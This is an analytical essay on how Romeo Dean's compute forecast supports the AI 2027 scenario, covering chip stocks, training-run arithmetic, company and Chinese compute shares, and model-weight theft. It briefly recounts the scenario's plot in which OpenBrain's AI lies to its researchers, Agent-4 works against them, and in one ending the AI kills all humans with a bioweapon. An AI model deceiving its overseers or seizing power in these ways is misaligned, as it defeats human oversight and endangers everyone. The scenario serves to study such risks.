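# How Romeo Dean's compute forecast shapes the AI 2027 scenario

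## What does the compute forecast say, and how does the scenario use it?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop over the next few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it in April 2025 as a narrative with dated events, together with several research supplements. They offered it as a best guess at one possible future. At the time, they thought artificial general intelligence was most likely to arrive in 2027, though their median dates were somewhat later.

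Most of the plot concerns two fictional companies, OpenBrain, the leading American AI developer, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese one. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. It trains a series of models, starting with Agent-0, and uses them for AI research, so each model speeds up development of the next. China steals one of the models in February 2027. Later that year, OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, as the AI Futures Project summarises it, OpenBrain carries on, the US government deploys the AI widely, and the AI kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, the US combines its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers. They build a superintelligence that serves a small committee of company leaders and officials.

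Progress in the scenario comes from better algorithms and more compute, the computing power of AI chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplies the numbers for compute. This supplement forecasts how many AI chips the world will have, who will use them and for what, and the scenario takes OpenBrain's training runs directly from it.

AI 2027 attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms. It uses a "progress multiplier" to describe how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than without it. OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, so one week of work then yields what a week and a half would have yielded without AI help. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take, so a shortage of chips can hold it down. It excludes growth in compute, which adds further progress. The multiplier is relative to the ordinary pace of progress. If the cost of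 training a model like GPT-4 ordinarily halved every year, a multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days. That would last only some weeks or months, until the AI researchers ran into the same limits that human researchers would have met years later.

### From chips to a world stock

Dean measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. He counts only chips that are at least about a quarter as efficient as the H100.

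Dean forecasts that the world's stock of AI compute will grow about 2.25x a year. He expects chip performance per unit of silicon area to improve 1.35x a year and manufacturers to produce 1.65x as much silicon area each year, which multiply to 2.23x before rounding. At 2.25x a year, the stock would grow from 10M H100e in March 2025 to about 93M in December 2027. Dean's year-by-year table ends slightly higher, at 100M.

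Dean extrapolates the efficiency figure from a historical trend and checks it against Nvidia's plans. Rubin, the chip generation due for wide use in 2027, should have six times the raw performance of an H100 on 2.4 times the silicon. That is a 2.5-fold gain in performance per unit of silicon over three years, or 1.35x a year.

Dean expects advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit AI chip production, rather than the making of the silicon itself. In 2023 AI chips took up at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, and Dean does not expect that share to pass about 40% by 2027. Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, has to feed the processor fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC had announced that it would expand packaging by 1.6x a year, and SK Hynix, the main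 memory supplier, projected similar growth in demand. Dean expects both packaging and memory to double each year instead, then divides by 1.2 because every new generation of chips is harder to make, which gives production growth of about 1.65x a year.

If that optimism proved wrong and capacity grew by only the announced 1.6x, the same deduction would leave 1.33x, and the stock would end 2027 near 50M H100e, half of Dean's figure.

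### The leading company and its training runs

At the end of 2024 OpenAI, which Dean uses as the illustrative leader, rented about 460,000 H100e, some 5% of the world's total. Dean forecasts that the leader will have up to 20% by December 2027. Because the total also grows tenfold, the leader's compute grows up to 40 times, from about 500,000 H100e to 20M. That is roughly 3.4x per year, with the total growing 2.25x and the leader's share 1.5x. Dean also puts the leading companies at 15–20% of the total, and at 15% the leader would have 15M H100e, a 30x increase.

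The training runs follow by multiplying further. OpenBrain trains Agent-1 from July 2025 to February 2026, when the world has 18M H100e. It uses 9% of them and devotes 40% of its own compute to training:

18,000,000 × 0.09 × 0.40 ≈ 650,000 H100e

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data, and in budgeting the company's compute Dean assumes 30% utilisation. Eight months are about 2.1 × 10⁷ seconds, so:

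650,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 2.1 × 10⁷ ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers. AI 2027 estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Agent-1's training run is 200 times as large. The same calculation reproduces the other rows of Dean's table to within rounding.

| Model | Training period | World stock (H100e) | OpenBrain's share | Part used for training | Training compute (FLOP) |
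|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10M | 6% | 40% | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18M | 9% | 40% | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38M | 14% | 36% | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Agent-3 | Mar 2027 – Aug 2027 | 60M | 16% | 24% | +1 × 10²⁸ |
| Agent-4 | Aug 2027 – Dec 2027 | 80M | 18% | 20% | +1 × 10²⁸ |

The plus signs mark compute that OpenBrain adds to an existing model. Dean expects no large pre-training run in 2027; instead, OpenBrain keeps improving its big model from 2026. Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

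### Which way the support runs

These numbers are evidence for the plot only to the extent that they don't already assume it. Dean describes the sections on production and distribution as "relatively informed and independent" of the scenario. The sections on usage inside the company, automated research and industry metrics are "far more conditional" on the rapid progress in the story.

The world stock can therefore support the plot, but OpenBrain's 35% allocation of its compute to experiments in late 2027 cannot support it in the same way. Dean arrives at that share because the story already has plenty of AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas. Citing the share as a reason to expect fast progress would be circular.

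Dean's status labels for the sections make this division less clear. He labels only the usage section as a best guess and not an informed forecast. He labels the section on automated research "uncertain but informed", even though one of its tables includes progress multipliers that come from the scenario's plot and climb from 4x to 2000x within a year.

The first group also depends slightly on the story. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a later scenario about Europe that builds on Dean's projections, describes them as not presupposing the other predictions in AI 2027. That is nearly right for production. Dean raises the efficiency of the average 2027 chip from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's because he expects AI to be helping design chips by then, but without this the year's output would fall only from 60M to 55M H100e. The leader's growing share depends more on the story, because Dean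 expects a lead in AI to compound, partly through revenue that buys more chips and partly through automated research.

The way the table's training runs are calculated changes around Agent-2. The first two rows need only the stock of compute, the company's share of it, and a 40% training fraction that Dean estimated from OpenAI's practice in 2024. The last two depend on a training fraction that falls as the research boom diverts chips to other uses. AI 2027 shifts its method at about the same point. The AI Futures Project says it mostly extends straight lines on compute, algorithms and benchmarks through the end of 2026. After that, AI accelerates its own development, and the project thinks events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster.

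### The world stock against chip sales

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is the best available check on the production half of the forecast. In this database, the research group uses company accounts and analysts' reports to estimate how many AI chips each large maker has delivered. Dean's 2.25x refers to the cumulative stock of all chips sold so far, which is easy to confuse with the number sold in one year. The two grow at different rates.

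Dean's estimate of yearly sales was close for 2024 and low for 2025. The supplement gives 5M H100e for 2024, and Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 5.3M. Dean projected 11M for all of 2025, but Epoch's count had already reached 9.7M by the end of September. Epoch AI found in "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months" (October 2026) that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. The comparable figure in Dean's table, growth in yearly output, ranges from 2.2x to 2.4x. An older Epoch estimate of 3.3x a year is still cited, but it starts in 2022 and so includes 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold.

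The comparison is similar for cumulative stock. Buyers had acquired about 20M H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), compared with 18M in the forecast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 reports that compute capacity grew 2.6x in the year to mid-2026. Applying that growth to the roughly 12M sold by mid-2025 gives about 31M for mid-2026, compared with 27M on a smooth curve through Dean's year-end figures.

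Chips take time to install after they are sold. If installation takes one quarter, about 16M H100e were running at the end of 2025, and if it takes two, about 12M. Dean's stock is a running total of production, so the like-for-like comparison is with chips sold, and by that measure the forecast was slightly low. But Dean then treats the whole stock as available for use, and compared with the chips running, the forecast was too high. In the worst case, having 12M instead of the forecast 18M is a delay of about six months at Dean's growth rate. That matters in a scenario that moves month by month, but it leaves the broad picture the same. Epoch AI and Dean also define the H100e differently. Epoch AI uses 8-bit operations, while Dean uses a measure that weights operations by their bit length, though Epoch AI considers that this rarely changes the ratios much.

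The leading company's compute has followed the 40x path so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and about 1.7M a year later. The later figure is close to the 1.6M behind Agent-1, which is 9% of 18M.

### When Rubin chips can start training models

One commenter objected that the forecast could be right about the year's total compute even if Nvidia's Rubin chips arrived too late for a particular training run. Nvidia planned to release Rubin 18 months to two years after its predecessor, Blackwell, so the first training on Rubin would begin in late 2026 at the earliest and more probably in 2027, perhaps in the second half. Until then, a company would have to use its existing Blackwell systems. The commenter estimated a maximum of about 10²⁸ FLOP for a model of late 2026 and 1–4 × 10²⁸ for one of late 2027, close to the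 scenario's figures for Agent-2 and Agent-4. The commenter disagreed with the forecast about the months in between, when OpenBrain would be waiting for new data centres and would have less compute than Dean's smooth curve implies.

Dean accepted most of this. The forecast already had Rubin coming into use in early 2027 and an early version of Agent-2, at 10²⁸ FLOP, in late 2026. Dean had written the forecast before learning that Nvidia planned to follow Rubin about a year later with a larger version, Rubin Ultra. That plan gives companies a reason to pace their building. Dean added that by this stage the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, begins to affect the forecast by creating urgent demand for chips.

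The evidence so far supports the later dates. Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, and Epoch AI wrote in October 2026 that shipments had only recently begun. Agent-2, due to finish training in March 2027, would therefore have to be trained almost entirely on Blackwell chips.

### The authors' own grading

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes compute growth as mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The project's best guess was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, though this guess was very uncertain because companies disclose so little.

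If the guess is right, a training run of Agent-1's size did not happen on schedule even though the chips for it existed. The least reliable factor in the multiplication would then be the last one, the 40% that goes into training the main model. There is some independent reason to doubt that figure, since Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

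Overall, the authors estimated that progress on their quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. A plain average over all fifteen graded predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them concerned compute. The authors preferred to average by category so that compute would not dominate, because most of their uncertainty about timelines lies in how capable a model a given amount of compute will produce. They also expected training compute and the human research workforce to grow more slowly. Accounting for that slowdown, they calculated at the time that the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between mid-2028 and mid-2030, rather than between late 2027 and mid-2029.

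Europe 2031 reports that forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project has world compute growing somewhat more slowly than the 2025 forecast, which reached 435 gigawatts of data-centre power by 2030. Europe 2031 itself estimates about 370 gigawatts by 2031. It expects annual growth to fall from about 2.2x now to 1.25x by 2031, mainly because of the limited supply of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Dean's supplement forecast a similar slowdown, with silicon production becoming the bottleneck after 2027. Most of that slowdown would come after OpenBrain, the scenario's leading AI company, has built its superintelligence.

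## Do the compute shares explain OpenBrain's lead and China's pooling of chips?

OpenBrain's compute grows faster than the world stock because its share of that stock keeps rising. Dean forecasts how much of the total each developer will use at the end of 2027, with OpenAI representing the leading developer. The figures below for Google, Meta and China cover only work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), so they exclude, for example, the recommendation systems that take up much of Google's and Meta's compute.

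| Developer | Share, end of 2024 | Share, end of 2027 | Time behind the leader in compute, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (as leader) | 5% | 20% | – |
| Google's AGI work | 6% | 16% | 2 months |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | 6 months |
| xAI | 2% | 9% or 12% | 8 or 5 months |
| Meta's AGI work | 4% | 6% | 12 months |
| China's AGI work | 2% or 3% | 12% | 5 months |

The last column converts shares into time. Dean has the leader's compute growing 3.4x a year, so the leader had 80% of its current compute about two months earlier. A rival with 16% of the world's compute against the leader's 20% is therefore two months behind. In general:

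months behind = 12 × ln(leader's share ÷ rival's share) ÷ ln(3.4)

A twofold advantage is worth about seven months. The lower of Dean's two figures for xAI is probably right, because he expects xAI to use all the compute it owns, and his ownership shares add up to 100% only if xAI owns 9%.

The scenario puts OpenBrain's American rivals three to nine months behind. Google, Anthropic and xAI are two to eight months behind in compute, so the compute shares fit the scenario well. But the shares are weak evidence for OpenBrain's lead, because Dean partly assumes it.

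### Why there is one leader

Dean estimates that Google was using more compute for AGI than OpenAI at the end of 2024. Google owned 21% of the world's AI compute and put about 30% of that into AGI work. Dean expects that proportion to reach 90% by the end of 2027. If Google still owned 21% of the world's AI compute then, its AGI work would use 19% of the world total, almost as much as OpenAI's. But Dean expects Google's share to fall to 18%, because it starts with plenty of compute and expands more slowly, while Microsoft's rises from 13% to 18% to supply OpenAI. Most of OpenAI's projected lead over Google comes from this judgement about how fast each company will add compute.

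Dean models a single leader because he expects a lead to compound. He calls this "a relatively high point of uncertainty" and adds that the figures could describe the top one to three companies. If they describe three companies of similar size, OpenBrain has no lead in compute, and its lead of three to nine months must come from something else. The AI Futures Project simply imagines the other companies three to nine months behind in late 2025. OpenBrain gains another advantage later in the scenario, when by early 2026 its AI assistants speed up its algorithmic progress more than its competitors' assistants speed up theirs.

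### How revenue pays for the leader's compute

Dean projects that the leader's revenue will rise from $4B in 2024 to $14B in 2025, $45B in 2026 and $140B in 2027, while its compute costs rise from $6B to $16B, $40B and $100B over the same years. Revenue first exceeds compute costs in 2026, so investors have to cover the difference until then. From late 2026 the leader builds its own data centres, spending about $90B to acquire 6% of the world's compute, and it rents the rest of its compute.

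The obvious objection to Dean's revenue trend is that it starts from only two figures, OpenAI's revenue in 2023 and 2024. These give a single growth rate, which can't show whether growth is slowing. Dean assumes that it slows gradually. He also cites FutureSearch, a forecasting group that looked at how quickly the fastest-growing companies had gone from $1B to $100B in revenue. Growing that much in four years would be a record, although the record time has been getting shorter.

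Revenue has since grown faster than this thin evidence gave reason to expect. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9B to $30B in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45B by May. Dean had expected the leading company to reach $50B by the end of 2026.

His projections of spending and power have also held up, as Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI show:

| | Forecast for the leader | OpenAI, reported or expected |
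|---|---|---|
| Compute spending, 2025 | $16B | $16B |
| Compute spending, 2026 | $40B | $50B |
| Power, end of 2025 | 2 GW | 1.9 GW |
| Power, end of 2026 | at least 4 GW | 5–6 GW |
| Power, end of 2027 | 10 GW | "low double-digit" GW |

The 2 GW and 4 GW figures come from the scenario, and the other forecasts come from Dean. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the $50B figure in testimony. The 5–6 GW comes from outside forecasters, and the last OpenAI entry comes from the company's internal forecast. The scenario overstates how many chips 2 GW would run. It gives OpenBrain 2.5M H100e at the end of 2025, well above OpenAI's 1.7M and the 1.6M that Dean's supplement implies.

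### One leader or several

The prediction that one company would pull away has fared worst. At the end of 2025, Anthropic probably had more than 1M H100e, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's roughly 4M working H100e, so it is unclear whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more. OpenAI's compute lead over Anthropic was about five months at most. The outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026, which would leave no clear gap between them.

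As Dean expected, companies used revenue to pay for compute, but this helped a follower catch up. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15B a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. A company with fast-growing revenue can rent chips from a weaker rival, so an early lead in compute may not last.

Compute is still concentrating in the top companies much as Dean forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their compute grows a third faster than the world's, which would give them 27–36% at the end of 2027. Dean's shares for the two add up to 31%. His forecast seems about right for the leading group, and it fits 2026 better when read as describing several companies rather than the plot's single leader.

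### China's chips and the Centralized Development Zone

In the scenario, China has 3M H100e in mid-2026, about 12% of the world's compute, up from 1.5M a year earlier. The AI Futures Project lists three sources of chips, which total 1.5M H100e and so cover only the year's additions. Smugglers bring in about 60,000 Nvidia GB300s, worth 450,000 H100e. Huawei makes 2M Ascend 910C chips, worth 800,000. Legal imports of about 1M weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H20, add 250,000.

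In the same months, the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research. Almost half of China's AI compute goes to a collective led by DeepCent, and more than 80% of new chips go to the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), a secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

By February 2027 the CDZ has 2M H100e, or 40% of the national total. AI 2027 derives this share from a doubling of China's stock since early 2026, with 80% of the new half going to the CDZ. This is slightly generous, because the policy starts only in mid-2026, when China already has 3M of the 5M H100e it will have by February 2027, and 80% of the remaining 2M is 1.6M. By August 2027 the CDZ has 5M H100e, or 60% of the national total, which implies about 8.3M nationwide. The CDZ therefore takes 3M of the 3.3M H100e that China adds in those six months, which fits the scenario's statement that close to all new compute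 now goes there.

### What pooling changes

If four Chinese companies shared 12% of the world's compute equally, each would have 3% to OpenBrain's 20% and be about 19 months behind in compute. A single project with all 10–12% would have at least half of OpenBrain's compute and be five to seven months behind. Pooling the existing chips would therefore shorten the gap by about a year.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) helps explain why pooling chips could work. Export controls affect a country's whole AI ecosystem more than they affect any one training run. A country that is short of chips overall can still supply one large project if its other users go without.

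OpenBrain's twofold lead over DeepCent in the scenario depends on China pooling nearly all its compute. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain 20% of the world's compute in August 2027 and China 10%, and describes almost all of China's compute as working for DeepCent. A footnote gives DeepCent the 60% of China's compute in the CDZ and another 15% elsewhere. With only that 75%, DeepCent would have 7.5% of the world's compute, and OpenBrain would have 2.7 times as much.

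China's chips are also weaker and more varied, so it needs more of them and has more trouble connecting them. Its programmers often have to work without CUDA, the standard software for programming Nvidia chips. In the scenario, a stolen American model fixes most of these problems within about a month, so the benefit of pooling depends partly on the theft.

Compute does not explain why DeepCent is only six months behind in mid-2026. Pooling has barely begun, and OpenBrain has around 12% of the world's compute, four times as much as a company with 3%. On compute alone, such a company would be more than a year behind. AI 2027 bases its six-month estimate on model releases instead, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 rivalled a model that OpenAI had released in December 2024. It estimates that the real gap was wider, since OpenAI had probably had a comparable model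 internally for some months. A six-month gap implies that Chinese companies get more out of their compute than American ones do.

How much pooling would change also depends on the starting point, for which Dean gives inconsistent figures. In one place he estimates that China used 14% of the world's compute in 2024 and put 20% of that into AGI work, which gives 3% of the world's total. In another he starts the AGI share at 2%, yet says that 40% of China's compute already went to AGI, which would give about 5%. The 2027 figure is 12% in each case, because it is 90% of a 13% national share. But China's AGI share would grow sixfold from the lowest starting point and little more than twofold from the highest.

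### How much compute China has in 2026

Recent estimates put China's share of the world's compute somewhat below the scenario's 12%. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Dan Wang puts the ratio at about seven in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026), and Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, puts it at ten in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten). In the scenario's August 2027, the ratio is seven to one and the two countries together have 80% of the world's compute. If they also have 80% today, these estimates give China between 7% and 10%.

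Pooling still makes sense at this lower share. OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, so a Chinese project with 8% would have had between half and four-fifths as much. Parrack estimates that, without pooling, a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which is a lead of about a year at the growth rate Dean gives the leader. Wang puts the gap between their models at six to nine months, so Chinese companies still seem to perform better than their compute would suggest.

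The Chinese government could not pool all of China's compute at Tianwan, however, because Chinese companies rent much of it abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a report in the South China Morning Post, puts this rented compute at about 1M H100e in 2026 and 2.8M by the end of 2027. Dean's share for China includes such compute, since he counts half of what the "rest of the world" owns, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore.

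Huawei's output is harder to estimate. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, report that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026 and rate each at 0.76 H100e, for a total of about 690,000 H100e. The scenario's forecast was 800,000 H100e in a single year, from more than twice as many chips, each with about half the rating.

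Estimates of Huawei's production in 2026 are lower still. Feith, at the Hudson Institute, cites a range equivalent to 62,000–160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, or roughly 155,000–400,000 H100e. Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* estimates that China's lack of high-bandwidth memory will limit production to 250,000–300,000 910C-class chips.

Those figures are hard to reconcile with sales data from the research firm IDC. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) reports IDC's count of 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, up 86% in a year. Older stock and weaker models may account for part of the difference. Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44%. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the resulting market shares, which are based on the number of chips, not their computing power.

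Even on the higher figures, Huawei is far from replacing foreign chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts its total compute output at about 4% of Nvidia's. AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, says in *Why America Wins* that SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, lacks the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses. It expects SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, with China relying on some smuggling.

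A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post about Huawei's large AI system, objected that Dean's section on production all but ignores China. That is fair, although Dean does account for Chinese production when he estimates shares. Another commenter defended the forecast, estimating that the system is about half as cost-efficient as American hardware and that the US invests four to five times as much as China. Together, those estimates give the US eight to ten times as much new compute, close to Parrack's ratio. The same commenter saw a serious chance of China overtaking the US after 2030, when China may have extreme-ultraviolet machines and American companies may be short of power.

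Until then, American export policy probably affects China's share more than Huawei does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. On May 31, 2026, according to Wing, the US instead tightened its controls by extending its licensing requirement to any buyer with a Chinese parent company. Pensalwar (2026), in *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, expects further controls and urges Congress to go beyond them. In the scenario, the US tightens its export rules in August 2027.

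### Whether China is building a CDZ

China has no known site on the scale of the CDZ. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of rooftop cooling equipment to estimate the power of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that its working chips amount to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. After a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. To match the scenario, China would need a site with 25 times Horinger's compute by February 2027, which is nearly twice that of Colossus 2.

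Chinese state projects have so far mostly linked computing centres. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes East Data, West Compute, a government programme to expand national computing capacity. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* covers a network that began operating in December 2025 and connects centres in 40 cities, reportedly at 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. If that figure holds for large training runs, China could pool compute without gathering the chips in one place, though it would lose the CDZ's security.

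CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will centralise its compute in clusters of 100,000 or more chips so that at least one company can come close to matching American training runs. The nearest current example is DeepSeek's reported plan for a data centre with 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). It would be large for China, but it would serve only one company and be far smaller than the CDZ.

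Hart also reports the government's target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030. If officials count the same 16-bit operations that Dean uses for the H100, the target equals 9.8M H100e. Dean forecasts that China will have about 13M H100e at the end of 2027.

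## Why does China steal a model, and how does the compute gap shape both endings?

In the scenario, China has no quick way to get more chips, and even with smuggling it has only 12% of the world's compute in mid-2026. Stolen model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, would let it get more research out of the chips it has. The AI Futures Project estimates that stealing Agent-1 in early 2026 would speed up China's research by nearly 50%. By January 2027, the latest version of Agent-1 doubles the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and Agent-2 triples it.

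A theft also saves the cost of training. At 30% utilisation, the 2M H100e in China's CDZ would need about a year to do the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP of computing behind Agent-2:

2 × 10²⁸ ÷ (2,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds

Running the finished model takes much less compute than developing it. Dean expects OpenBrain to use only 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, so DeepCent, with half the compute, could run as many copies by using 12%.

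Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, also thinks a lagging country would gain the most from stealing an unreleased model that accelerates AI research. Banerjee adds that weights alone reveal little about how a company trains its models. China would need spies to learn that, and it has them in the scenario.

### Stealing early or waiting

In mid-2026, Chinese intelligence agencies think they could steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. Stealing Agent-1 would help China immediately, but only modestly. China could gain more by waiting for a later model, but OpenBrain's security might be too good by then. China waits and steals Agent-2 in February 2027.

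*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another of the scenario's supplements, estimates how this trade-off changes, using RAND's five security levels. Level 3 protects against criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 against the standard operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 against a top-priority state operation costing up to $1B. To reach a level, a company must have a 95% chance of stopping that kind of attacker from stealing its best model's weights within two months.

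| | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's weight security level | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| File size of the best model | 4 TB | 8 TB | 10 TB | 8 TB | 5 TB |
| OpenBrain's progress multiplier | 1.3 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent's progress multiplier | 1.15 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |

On these figures, China is right to wait, because the value of the best model rises quickly through 2026 while OpenBrain's security stays too weak to stop a state. OpenBrain moves to security level 4 partly in response to the theft. China might have gained by waiting a few more weeks for Agent-3, which raises OpenBrain's multiplier to 4 in March, but it could not have known how long the opportunity would last.

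The evidence for a theft at some point is stronger than the evidence for its timing. At a security workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030. Dean bases the details partly on a poll of ten people, who gave a 47% chance that the US government would discover a 2027 theft within a month, and a 42% chance that OpenAI's Stargate cluster, or one of similar size, would reach level 5 before 2028. He raised both figures because the scenario has faster AI progress and more government involvement. The security forecast therefore depends on the scenario's plot, much as the later sections of the compute forecast do.

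Insiders are the main reason Dean puts OpenAI and Anthropic at only level 2 at the end of 2024. He assumes about 1,000 of their employees work with model weights in their daily research. A change at Anthropic in 2025 suggests this problem is hard to fix. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the company narrowed the security standard for its next tier of models just before applying it. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees with any access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt was less sure because outsiders don't know how many employees have that access.

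### Why China steals only once

After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections between its data centres and the outside. Agent-3's file is about 10 terabytes, so a similar theft would now take more than three months. US intelligence agencies expect to notice the preparations for a larger operation.

A member of the scenario's team wrote in a forum discussion that the choice between one theft and several had been a toss-up. The team settled on one because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make a second theft slower and harder, and because China was only two or three months behind and had little to gain from it. If China took from April to July to steal Agent-3, OpenBrain would already be close to having Agent-4 by the time the copy arrived.

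This reasoning depends on the file staying large. A commenter who reviewed the scenario before publication thought China would probably steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well. They pointed out that companies were moving towards smaller models trained with more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and that an attacker might be able to compress the stolen model.

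Dean's figures support this objection. If the limits on outgoing data stretch the theft of a 10-terabyte file to three months, a 5-terabyte file would take six weeks. In the compute supplement, Dean forecasts that the best model will shrink further, to 2 trillion parameters by the end of 2027. At one byte each, that is about 2 terabytes, which would take less than three weeks to steal. Because this first defence weakens as its models become more efficient, OpenBrain has to reach level 5 on schedule.

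Research secrets are harder to protect than weights because the most important ones fit into a few kilobytes. Dean estimates that stealing them requires about a million times less data than stealing weights, although the amounts he gives, 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month, differ by a factor of two billion. One spy keeps sending secrets to Beijing until August 2027, so China learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 without having either model.

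### What the theft cannot repair

By August 2027, DeepCent has improved the stolen Agent-2 but is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". It is two months behind, and its multiplier is 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25.

The theft narrows the gap only briefly. In December 2026, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.33 times DeepCent's. The ratio falls to 1.25 in April 2027, then rises to 2.5 in August and 5 in December.

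Compute explains only part of the difference. DeepCent is still working with a version of Agent-2 while OpenBrain has Agent-3, so some of the difference must come from the models. Sabotage contributes little at first but causes much of the late widening. Dean estimates that in August, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 10% and Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain by 3%. Without these attacks, the ratio would still be 2.3. By December the slowdowns are 40% and 5%, and without them the ratio would be about 3.2 instead of 5.

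DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace for six months but ends up only two months behind, because OpenBrain is accelerating. OpenBrain's multiplier grows fivefold between April and August, doubling about every seven weeks. If DeepCent has made half as much progress since the theft, it is roughly where OpenBrain was one doubling earlier. The two-month gap is still large, because OpenBrain makes nearly three years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in the two months before its multiplier reaches 25 in August.

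### The argument over Agent-4

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. The safety team wants to stop using it and return to Agent-3. The main objection is that DeepCent is just two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead. An Oversight Committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. The compute gap makes the decision difficult, but it is the same in both endings, so it does not determine the vote.

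The objection is also weaker than it sounds, because in August the White House had already drawn up a plan to take the data centres of OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain if the US lead came under threat. The committee could therefore have used the extra compute to make up for time lost in a pause. However, the AI Futures Project expected a huge political and legal fight if the rival companies' leaders resisted.

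### How the merger wins back the lead

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains Safer-1, a model whose reasoning humans can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20x, compared with 70x for Agent-4. DeepCent has caught up by December.

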